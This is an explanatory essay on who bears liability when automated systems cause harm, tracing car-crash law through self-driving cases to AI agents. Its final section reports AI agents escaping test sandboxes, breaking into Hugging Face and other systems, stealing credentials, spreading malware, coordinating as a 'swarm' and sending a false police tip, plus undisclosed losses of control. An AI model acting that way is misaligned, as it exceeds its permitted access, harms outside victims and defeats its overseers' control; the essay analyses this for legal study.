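If AI agents follow the history of the car, five things should happen. Each prediction could turn out to be wrong.

1. Users and injured outsiders will get the blame before developers do. Drivers and pedestrians bore most of it for about six decades before the public turned to the design of cars. The prediction fails if courts, regulators and news reports hold developers mainly responsible in most of the early disputes.

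2. A duty on developers to limit harm when somebody else makes a mistake will come late, and victims will have to prove that a safer design was available. *Larsen* came 52 years after *MacPherson*. The prediction fails if appeals courts recognize this duty before they have settled what users and deployers owe, or if they recognize it without asking for a safer design.

3. Federal safety rules for AI will bring a fight over whether victims can still sue under state law. Carmakers and crash victims were still fighting over the 1966 Act in the Supreme Court in 2011. Some commentators have already proposed that the federal government block injury suits over self-driving cars, which Johnson (2021), in *Overhyping Mass Torts for Autonomous Vehicles*, calls unwarranted. The prediction fails if Congress sets safety rules and nobody seriously disputes their effect on lawsuits.

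4. Lawmakers will require insurance before they stop asking about fault, and no-fault schemes will prove fragile. The prediction fails if lawmakers start paying victims regardless of fault without first requiring insurance or setting up a common fund. It also fails if a no-fault scheme spreads to most states and lasts for decades.

5. Companies that build the surroundings in which agents act will stay mostly shielded, as road agencies have. The prediction fails if courts regularly make them pay for systems that worked as designed.

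The fourth has less evidence behind it than the others. Massachusetts required insurance 44 years before its no-fault law took effect, but most of the other no-fault states did both at about the same time. Workers' compensation is also a no-fault scheme, but it has lasted for more than a century and, unlike car no-fault, replaced nearly all the lawsuits. Gifford cites estimates that administration takes 15 to 20 percent of the cost of workers' compensation claims and 50 to 55 percent of the cost of tort claims. An AI scheme that replaced nearly all lawsuits might last much longer than Colorado's did, if a legislature were willing to pass it.

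### Where the comparison is weakest

In *Commuting to Mars*, a reply to Abraham and Rabin, the law professor Ryan Calo cautions against designing law around a technology's current form, and recalls forecasts of "smart roads" that never came true. Graham (2024), in *Of Frightened Horses and Autonomous Vehicles*, points out that the first lawsuits over an invention may differ from later ones yet still set lasting rules. AI agents already differ from cars in ways that should change the predictions.

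A few large companies build the most capable models, so somebody harmed by an AI agent often has a very rich company to sue, whereas Rosa Lewis faced a nineteen-year-old driver with no money. Suits against AI developers should therefore come sooner than suits over car design did. The fight over federal rules should also be harder, because a few companies can agree on what to ask Congress for more easily than thousands can.

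Agents can also leave detailed logs, which may show every instruction and step, whereas police arriving at a car crash had to guess what the driver had done. Gifford expects data recorders in self-driving cars to make claims much easier to prove. Logs should do the same for agents, which weakens the case for abandoning fault. They could also help plaintiffs prove that a safeguard would have prevented the harm. Huddell's widow lost because she could not show what a different head restraint would have done, but an expert can give an agent the same task again with an extra safeguard. If the harm occurs in 30 of 100 runs without the safeguard and 3 of 100 with it, the safeguard would probably have prevented nine in ten such harms. Evidence like this should establish the developer's duty sooner. But the companies usually hold the logs, and a log that begins with the user's careless instruction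 makes it easy to blame the user.

Contracts work in the opposite direction. Pedestrians never signed anything with Ford, but users and deployers accept a developer's terms, which may leave them with the losses. Courts can override such terms. In *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Company* (1964), which Hyperdimensional discusses, California's supreme court held that a contract limiting a seller's liability did not protect the seller from strict liability for an injury. Judges are more willing to enforce these terms when a business has lost only money, so contracts should strengthen the prediction that users pay first and help protect infrastructure providers from claims by their own customers. Car buyers won claims against manufacturers long before pedestrians did, but with AI, outsiders could win before users because the contracts do not bind them.

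Most harm by AI agents so far has not been physical. An agent may delete files, leak private information or spend money it should not. American tort law allows much less recovery for purely financial losses than for physical injuries, and lost data does not prompt public mourning as deaths do. This should delay the developer's duty, or narrow it to physical injury and property damage.

Developers can copy a model at almost no cost, so one flaw can appear in a million places on the same day. Car insurance works because crashes are mostly independent. Insurers will be warier of agents that might all fail together, which should delay compulsory insurance or force governments to share the risk. But a developer that runs its own model can correct every copy with one update, whereas Ford had to recall 1.5 million cars. A company that leaves a known flaw unfixed when the fix is that easy will look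 careless, which is another reason to expect its duty sooner. A developer cannot recall copies of a model it has published for anyone to download, so the blame for those will more likely stay with whoever is running them.

AI also changes much faster than cars did. Four years passed between Larsen's crash and his appeal, and nearly seven between Clementina Guillen-Alejandre's death and the Supreme Court's decision. AI developers may replace a model several times in that period, so a court could be deciding whether a design was reasonable after everyone has stopped using it. Each shift in blame should take fewer years than it did with cars, but it may span more generations of the product. If courts are too slow, regulators and insurers will probably set the working rules first.

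Finally, a car crash seldom harms more than a few people, while an AI agent with access to a power grid or a bank's systems might cause more damage than its developer could pay for. A company with $20 billion has no more to fear from owing $500 billion than from owing $50 billion, since either would bankrupt it and leave victims without full compensation. Private insurance would not cover the gap, and governments are more likely than insurers to end up paying, whatever the law says about fault. Legislators also have a reason to set safety rules before the first disaster. Congress did not set them for cars until about 49,000 people were dying in crashes each year.

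## Who is blamed when the car drives itself?

Self-driving cars offer an early test of the first two predictions, because they are both cars and AI systems. They differ in how much the person inside must do. A driver using Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and keeps its distance from the car ahead, must watch the road the whole time. A Waymo robotaxi has nobody at the wheel. Companies usually test such cars with an employee in the driver's seat to take over if the software fails. One of these test cars was the first self-driving car to kill a pedestrian.

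### A death in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, when a Volvo running Uber's experimental software hit her at 39 miles an hour. The only person in the car was its operator, Rafaela Vasquez. Investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and from a camera pointed at Vasquez. This is the sequence in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

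| Seconds before impact | Software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "other" and "vehicle" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds off braking for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Facing the road |
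| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |

The software predicted where an object would go from its type and its earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but the software treated her as a series of new objects, either standing still or traveling along the next lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian. In the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, an investigator wrote that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". According to the final report, though, the software could predict that someone would cross mid-block, but only from the person's movement and only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing mid-block. The software's design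 still assumed that people would follow the crossing rule that motor clubs had promoted in the 1920s.

Uber had programmed the one-second pause to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. It was not designed to make an unavoidable crash less severe, though *Larsen* had required roughly that of carmakers fifty years earlier. Police estimated that the car could slow at 0.92 times the acceleration of gravity on that road. At that rate, allowing a fifth of a second for the brakes to take hold, full braking from the moment the software predicted the collision would have cut the impact speed to about 15 miles an hour.

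Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking during tests, because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo's simulations suggested that its system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to log events. It then cut the crew to one so it could run more cars. In under a year it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy and fired nine of them. But it rarely checked the in-car videos, and investigators found no sign that it had ever reviewed Vasquez's. Her phone was streaming a television show on the night of the crash. Her lawyers said she was looking at a work messaging program on a different phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

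The road also contributed. The median had an X-shaped brick pattern that looked like a footpath, although signs told people not to cross there. After the crash, the city replaced the bricks with rocks.

### The operator convicted, the company cleared

Within days, Tempe's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the operator were possible. The county prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to a neighboring county. That county's prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company in a one-page letter that did not explain why, and sent the case back (Polk, 2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame, because with one person in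 the car a crash was only a matter of time. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only".

Uber paid Herzberg's family a settlement soon after the crash and closed its Arizona testing program, Fortune (2019) reported. Branch Lewis's mother, by contrast, had received nothing from the owner of the car that killed him.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the "probable cause". The contributing factors it listed were Uber's weak risk assessment and oversight, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's light supervision. The board does not assign blame, and federal law keeps its reports out of damages suits. But a single probable cause is easy to read as a verdict, as the "critical reason" in NHTSA's crash survey was. When prosecutors charged Vasquez, DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020) reported that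 the board had found her to be the main cause.

The board's own analysis called long distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that nearly always works. It also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid or soften the crash. Both findings can be true. Vasquez was careless, and Uber had given her a job that people predictably do badly. Visual Expert, a site on human factors, overstates the problem when it argues that the board contradicted itself by documenting how badly people supervise machines and then naming the supervisor as the cause.

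### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a complicated automated system, Elish argues, the nearest human operator can end up absorbing the blame, which protects the reputation of the system and its designers.

The idea came from the history of aircraft autopilots, which Elish had studied with Tim Hwang. Federal rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, even though software does much of the flying. Regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the software has still met its specification, so only the pilot is left to blame.

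Elish's main aviation case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a junior pilot pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down. News reports focused on the pilots' confusion and gave much less coverage to the sensors, which Airbus already knew could ice up and had begun to replace, or to the controls, which did not let one pilot feel what the other was doing.

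The operator does not always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the public blamed the manufacturer. Elish suggests this was because the technicians could not see that anything was wrong, and because months of inquiry had traced the fault to the software before the accidents became widely known.

The crumple zone idea fits the first days after the Tempe crash, when television stations repeatedly showed the video of Vasquez looking down. The software's failures came out two months later. The idea also fits the criminal case, because Vasquez was prosecuted and Uber was not. It fits Vasquez less well than the Air France pilots. They were trying to save the plane, while she was not watching the road, so she deserved blame, though not all of it. Uber also faced consequences. The governor suspended its testing,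 and the company rewrote its software, restored the second operator and confined its tests to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at 25 miles an hour.

### A jury divides the blame

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit an SUV parked off the road. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. Benavides Leon died and Angulo was badly hurt.

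McGee settled with the families, and in August 2025 a federal jury in Miami decided the case against Tesla. It found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. The figures in Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) are Tesla's share only, and dividing them by 0.33 gives the full loss:

| | Full loss | Tesla's 33 percent |
|---|---|---|
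| Benavides's estate | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Compensation | $129 million | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages | | $200 million |
| Tesla's total | | $242.6 million |

The driver's share of the fault reduced the compensation Tesla owed by two-thirds but did not reduce the punitive award. Without that award, Tesla would have owed less than the $60 million settlement that Electrek (2026) reports it had turned down.

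The families argued that the car lacked a block on using Autopilot on roads like this one, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. Tesla's side answers that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of speed. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) adds that no car of 2019 would have prevented the crash, that the missing features were not standard, and that braking for objects outside the lane would make cars brake for phantom hazards. It warns that punishing companies for leaving out further safeguards will discourage them from offering any.

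The point about phantom braking describes a real trade-off. The argument about custom is weaker, because General Motors had sold a system since 2017 that worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to watch the driver. It is harder to say whether those features would have stopped McGee. The families' best argument is that a driver who could not switch on Autopilot would have been less likely to take his eyes off the road to look for a phone.

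Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal. On July 9, several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla's appeal, which was still pending in August. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive award has no legal basis when the jury found the driver primarily responsible. Florida's attorney general, joined by Alabama's and Georgia's, asked the court to throw out the judgment or cut the punitive award to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The cut would bring the total to about $170 million, based on Tesla's share of the compensation.

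The punitive award is most at risk. In February 2025 a Florida appeals court refused to let another family seek punitive damages over a fatal Autopilot crash, partly because Tesla had met industry standards and warned drivers to pay attention. The liability finding looks safer, because the jury heard evidence of specific alternatives and still assigned most of the fault to McGee.

### Tesla settles, and the data decides

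Tesla has since kept similar cases away from juries. In June 2026 it settled a suit over a 2023 crash in Arizona, in which a Tesla using the company's more advanced "Full Self-Driving" system killed a pedestrian (Chen, 2026, *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving*). The crash had also prompted a federal defect investigation (Claims Journal, 2026, *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving*).

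In September Tesla settled with the family of Genesis Mendoza Martinez, who died in California in 2023 when his Model S, on Autopilot, hit a fire truck at about 70 miles an hour. A jury would have considered Elon Musk's marketing claims (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*). The judge had already ruled that the name "Autopilot" was misleading and that the family could sue over what Musk had said about it. A company that advertises a car as better than a human driver has trouble arguing that the driver should have known not to trust it.

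In other cases, the evidence points to the driver's actions. In June 2026 the family of a 76-year-old woman sued Tesla and the driver after a Model 3 crashed into her home in Katy, Texas (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*). The NTSB then found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and "overrode" Autopilot (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). Investigators can now read such details from the car instead of relying on the driver's word, which is fairer when the driver is wrong about what the car was doing. But the data does not settle why someone pressed the pedal, or whether the design made the mistake more likely.

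### When nobody is at the wheel

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the child ran out from behind a tall parked SUV and the car braked from 17 miles an hour to under 6 before the impact. It estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles an hour. NHTSA opened an investigation within days, and the NTSB opened its own. NHTSA was examining whether the car had been cautious enough for a street beside a school at drop-off time, which is what a court would ask about a human driver.

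Regulators have handled Waymo's other failures mostly through recalls. In May 2025 the company recalled about 1,200 vehicles after minor collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. In December 2025 it recalled about 3,000 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses, after the Austin school district reported at least 19 cases. These recalls were software updates, and Waymo had installed the first update before it announced the recall. Human drivers would have been ticketed for each illegal pass, and their violations would not have been treated as a defect.

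Waymo designs the driving software, owns the cars and decides where they go, so one company takes the place of driver, owner and, in part, carmaker. That makes it hard for Waymo to blame anyone except other drivers or the person its car hit. Its account of the Santa Monica crash emphasized how suddenly the child appeared. That account may well be accurate, but pedestrians will probably hear the argument more often, because they are the only other people involved in many of these crashes.

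In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman, threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by the rival company Cruise, and fled. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Although the human driver caused the crash, public anger fell mostly on Cruise, especially after California regulators said it had not been open with them about the dragging. They suspended its permits, and General Motors, its owner, later closed the robotaxi business. The accident resembled a crashworthiness case, in which a carmaker can be liable for making injuries worse even if someone else caused the crash.

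### What experiments find about blame

In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people about hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian while a person and a machine shared the driving. One of them drove, and the other was supposed to step in if needed. When only the person or only the machine made a mistake, people blamed that one more. When both did, they blamed the machine less than the person. Awad and colleagues concluded that juries might let makers of faulty systems off too lightly, and that federal rules might be needed instead. Both the person and the machine made mistakes in the Tempe crash and, according to the jury, in the Key Largo crash.

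Several later studies found instead that people blame the automated car or its maker more. In *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human-Automation Cooperation* (2022), Peng Liu and Yong Du gave about a thousand people descriptions of the same crash, caused either by the automation or by the human driver. Participants judged the crash more harshly when the automation caused it, blamed the system and its makers more, and wanted more compensation for the victim. In *Blaming Automated Vehicles in Difficult Situations* (2021), Matija Franklin, Awad and David Lagnado found that people blamed both humans and machines somewhat less when the situation was hard, but still blamed the machine more. In *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,677 people on crashes that were entirely another driver's fault. Participants held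 the maker of a self-driving car more liable than a human driver or the maker of an ordinary car in the same position, because they found it easier to imagine the self-driving car avoiding the crash.

These results are less contradictory than they look. The later studies mostly compare a machine acting alone with a human acting alone, and people blame the machine more. Awad and colleagues study crashes in which a human and a machine share control of a car, and there the human takes some of the blame that would otherwise fall on the machine. Blame may therefore depend more on whether a person was supposed to be watching than on how badly the software failed.

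People may also blame an occupant who has no control over the car. In *Not in Control, but Liable?* (2024), Zhai, Wang and Liu ran seven experiments with 2,668 people about cars that injured a pedestrian. Participants held the occupant of a driverless car more responsible than the passenger in an ordinary taxi, though neither was driving, apparently because they thought someone who chooses a driverless car should foresee what it might do. All of these studies used short descriptions of imaginary crashes, while jurors hear weeks of evidence, so the direction of the results is more useful than their size.

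### Different legal answers

Britain decided who pays for accidents caused by self-driving cars before it had any. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the injured person, who does not have to prove that the driver was careless or the software defective. If the car injures a cyclist who loses £200,000 and was 25 percent at fault, the insurer pays £150,000. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The Act also covers the insured person in the car, but the insurer can limit or refuse payment to an owner who failed to install a safety-critical update.

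Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge", whom prosecutors cannot charge for how the car drives itself, for example if it speeds or runs a red light. A company, usually the manufacturer, answers to regulators for the car's driving and can be fined. The user-in-charge must still take over when the car signals them to, and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

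The Act removes much of the moral crumple zone, but only for cars that the government has authorized as able to drive themselves safely without anyone watching. It would probably not have protected Vasquez, who was the safety driver in a test car, or McGee, whose car required him to pay attention, because neither kind of car qualifies. The crumple zone is most likely to appear in these situations. MIT Technology Review reports that Elish suggested regulators should consider whether the job a company gives a safety driver is reasonable, but neither British Act requires a court to consider this.

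Until recently, California's traffic law assumed a human driver. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn but had no driver to ticket. Under a law that took effect in July 2026, officers can send the company a "notice of noncompliance", which it must report to the state's motor vehicle department. The notice carries no automatic fine, so for now a company faces less immediate punishment for an illegal U-turn than a person would. However, regulators can restrict a company's permit if it receives many notices.

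Congress has not settled the question nationally. In 2017 the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act, sponsored by Representative Bob Latta, which would have stopped states from setting their own performance standards for self-driving systems but preserved the right to sue under state law, as the 1966 Act had. A similar Senate bill stalled, partly over whether companies could use contracts to make riders give up that right. In 2026 Latta proposed a new version that would require companies to document why their systems are safe and would again limit what states can require.

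### The first two predictions so far

The first prediction, that users and injured outsiders get the blame before developers, holds fairly well where a person is supposed to supervise. Prosecutors charged Vasquez, and in 2022 they charged a California driver whose Tesla had run a red light on Autopilot and killed two people, which NHPR describes as probably the first felony case of its kind. The Miami jury put two-thirds of the fault on McGee. The prediction does badly where nobody supervises, because regulators and the public blamed Waymo and Cruise first. It is also little help in predicting who pays. Uber settled, and Tesla, though found only a third at fault, owes far more than the total compensatory damages.

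Much of this pattern depends on the order in which companies sold their products. If robotaxis had come before Autopilot, most early disputes would have been about companies, and the prediction would look wrong. The prediction should therefore apply to an AI agent mainly when someone is expected to watch it. A developer that tells users to check every step puts them in roughly McGee's position.

The second prediction was that a duty to guard against other people's mistakes would come late and require proof of a safer design. The families in *Benavides* did have to name safer designs, but the duty did not come very late. Tesla released Autopilot in October 2015, and less than ten years later the jury held it liable for failing to allow for a careless driver. The equivalent duty took much longer to reach carmakers. However, Tesla is a carmaker, and courts had long accepted that carmakers must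 plan for bad driving, so the case is weaker evidence of how quickly courts would impose the duty on a company that sells only software.

The prediction is about appeals courts, so the Eleventh Circuit's ruling in *Benavides* will be the better test. That court will apply Florida law, and Florida's own courts will be free to disagree with it, as state courts were with *Evans* and *Larsen*.

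## Who is liable today when an AI agent causes harm?

Courts can draw on a century of car cases when a self-driving car crashes, but far fewer cases when an AI agent breaks into a company's computers. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that models they were testing had entered real systems belonging to others.

### What the agents did

In July, OpenAI tested how well its models could hack. It reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability and ran them in an environment it had tried to cut off from the internet. Agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took complete control of at least one and downloaded four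 private code repositories. Hugging Face found that they had also reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Inside OpenAI's own network, the agents could read 956 stored secrets.

OpenAI (2026) admitted on July 21 that its models were responsible for the attack. In August, it called the attack a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company quarantined the model that had done most of the damage, delayed its main training runs and promised tighter isolation and monitoring.

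Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three break-ins, which *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes. It had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm had left the connection open. Claude took credentials from one company and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In another test it published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company unconnected to the exercise. The two victims Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed anything. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case on September 9, after widening its search to 481 million transcripts, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

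Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". In July it thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' alignment. In September it judged the models' behavior misaligned, because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. The difference could matter in court, because a bad test setup suggests that whoever ran the test was careless, while a reckless model suggests a defect that would concern everyone who uses the model.

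### Was OpenAI careless?

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its help afterward and saw "no malicious intent", TechCentral.ie reports. But if Hugging Face did sue, negligence would be the obvious claim. The facts are unusually simple because OpenAI built the model, ran it and set its task, so it could not blame a separate developer, deployer or user.

Whether OpenAI took reasonable care depends on what it could have foreseen. In late May, one of its teams noticed that an agent had accessed the internet without permission. On July 4, agents overloaded an internal service and caused an outage. The security team blocked the weaknesses it knew about, and OpenAI resumed the hacking tests. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer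 hacking spree*).

OpenAI says the people who handled the outage did not know the significance of what the other team had seen. That explanation would help it little in a negligence case, because courts generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn on the job, and failing to pass on a warning can itself be careless.

The warning matters because judges weigh the cost of a precaution against the likelihood and size of the harm, as they did with the Volkswagen microbus. Suppose better isolation would have cost OpenAI $1 million in delays, and a break-in would cost other companies $10 million. If the chance of a break-in is 5 percent, the expected harm is $500,000, and skipping the precaution looks reasonable. If the signs from May should have raised OpenAI's estimate of that chance to 20 percent, the expected harm is $2 million, and skipping the precaution looks careless.

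OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that California's suit seems to single out OpenAI over a problem every major lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That is a fair complaint about the choice of defendant but a weak defense to a charge of carelessness, because a whole industry can be careless. In 1932, a federal appeals court held a tugboat company liable for not carrying radios that would have warned of a storm, although few tugboats had them.

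Hugging Face would have more trouble recovering its losses, which were probably the cost of investigating and rebuilding its systems. In 2019 California's supreme court held that businesses near a huge gas leak outside Los Angeles could not recover lost income in negligence, because their claims involved no injury or property damage. Hugging Face would have to argue that a break-in damages a server or its data in roughly the way a collision damages a car. A court might well agree, but this argument is harder than the one Donald MacPherson had to make about his broken wheel.

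### An employee that is not a person

If one of its employees had broken into Hugging Face to finish an assignment, OpenAI might have been vicariously liable even if its managers had been careful. But vicarious liability makes one legal person pay for another's wrong, and an AI agent is not a legal person. The American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, so on that view an AI agent is more like a car than a chauffeur.

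A judge could still apply the employee rule by analogy, and would then have to ask whether the agents were doing OpenAI's work, as judges did with chauffeurs who took side trips. Most of the agents were trying to pass OpenAI's test by means it had tried to prevent, and employers are often liable when an employee does assigned work in a forbidden way. However, OpenAI also found that some agents had stopped working on their own tasks and were helping a group that their messages called a "swarm", which looks more like a side trip.

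Courts have so far avoided this puzzle by treating an AI system's output as the act of the company that deployed it. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told him he could claim a bereavement discount after flying. The airline then refused to pay it. In 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found the airline negligent and awarded him about 800 Canadian dollars. It rejected the airline's argument, which it summarized as a claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". *AI and Liability*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), mistakenly attributes that wording to the airline.

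A German court went further in June 2026 and held Google liable for false statements in the AI summaries above its search results. Google had argued that users could check the answers themselves and knew not to trust AI blindly. According to Schneier, the court called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". He estimates that Google could be producing 16,000 wrong summaries a second, based on five trillion searches a year and a 10 percent error rate. The true number is lower because not every search produces a summary, but even a small fraction of 16,000 a second could lead to many claims.

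Schneier defends these rulings by arguing that if a company is liable for its human writers, lawyers and doctors but not for the AI that replaces them, it has a reason to choose the AI even when the AI is worse. This argument is persuasive for chatbots, which companies deliberately offer to the public. It is less clear how far it applies to a break-in that nobody at OpenAI wanted.

Agency law can also apply to the company that supplies the AI. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) describes a discrimination case against Workday, whose software screens job applicants. A court let the claims go ahead on the theory that Workday's screening tool had acted as an agent of the employers who used it, so Workday might be liable alongside them.

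### A crime that nobody commits

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally get into a computer without authorization. It also lets victims sue, but not over the negligent design of software. OpenAI's engineers did not intend for their agents to enter Hugging Face, so this law probably does not apply to them.

A federal hacking claim may be easier to bring against a company whose agent does what the company intended than against one whose agent goes out of control and steals another company's passwords. Perplexity, an AI search company, built a shopping agent that logged in to customers' Amazon accounts at their request. In March 2026, a federal court ordered Perplexity to stop for the time being because Amazon had not authorized the agent, even though the customers had. Perplexity appealed to the Ninth Circuit.

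*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, on this gap. An agent may do something that would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". The agent cannot be prosecuted, and most serious crimes require intent, which the people who built and ran the agent did not have. Without a guilty person, there is no wrong for which an employer could be held liable. Someone could still be liable for negligence, but only if they failed to take reasonable care, and an agent can act unexpectedly even when the company was careful.

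Anthropic's disclosure that its models had sent the police a fake tip during testing shows how easily questions of liability could come up. Knowingly making a false report is a crime in most places, but no one at Anthropic had decided to make one.

The gap Weil describes is real, but it probably does not cover most of what happened in 2026, when the developers ignored or missed signs that their tests were unsafe. It will matter more as developers become more careful. It also complicates the Trump administration's argument that existing liability law is better than new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that under the best system "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", but under current law they are not always liable. Bills in Congress would extend developers' liability.

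### The first suits

Hugging Face did not file either of the two main suits over the Hugging Face attack. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, filed the first on September 29 in San Francisco. ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports LASST's allegation that about 700 agents took part. LASST relies on California's hacking law, which covers anyone who "knowingly" causes unauthorized access, and on the state's unfair competition law, which lets plaintiffs sue over business practices that break other laws. It wants a court order barring OpenAI from doing this again.

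LASST was not hacked itself, so to show a loss it argues that the attack forced it to divert staff and money. California's supreme court accepted this kind of loss from a doctors' association in 2023. LASST also has to prove knowledge. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports its claim that OpenAI's staff acted "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Willful blindness means suspecting the truth and deliberately not checking, which is much worse than carelessness. A team that saw something in May and did not grasp its importance was probably only careless, unless internal documents show more. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

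LASST cites AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026, to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the main clause, which bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a suit by arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm". In *Lewis v. Amorous*, the men who kept the car escaped liability partly because a responsible driver had come between them and the death. AB 316 prevents a company from using its own agent to escape liability in that way.

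AB 316 removes one defense and adds no new duty. A plaintiff still has to prove negligence, a defect or, in LASST's case, knowledge. Defendants can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was at fault. The law therefore would not close Weil's gap, since a company that took reasonable care would not need the defense that AB 316 abolished.

Bonta's suit, filed on November 16, avoids some of LASST's problems. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and created a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a whole community shares. The state does not have to show that it lost money. The nuisance theory has worked in California before, notably against companies that promoted lead paint for homes, but courts elsewhere have been reluctant to extend it.

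According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 cases. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that agents also took data from Australian government websites and reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses. The two sides seem to disagree about how OpenAI discovered the attack. Bonta says OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face, while OpenAI's August report attributes the discovery to an alert from its own monitoring on July 19. Even by OpenAI's account, the alert came three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in.

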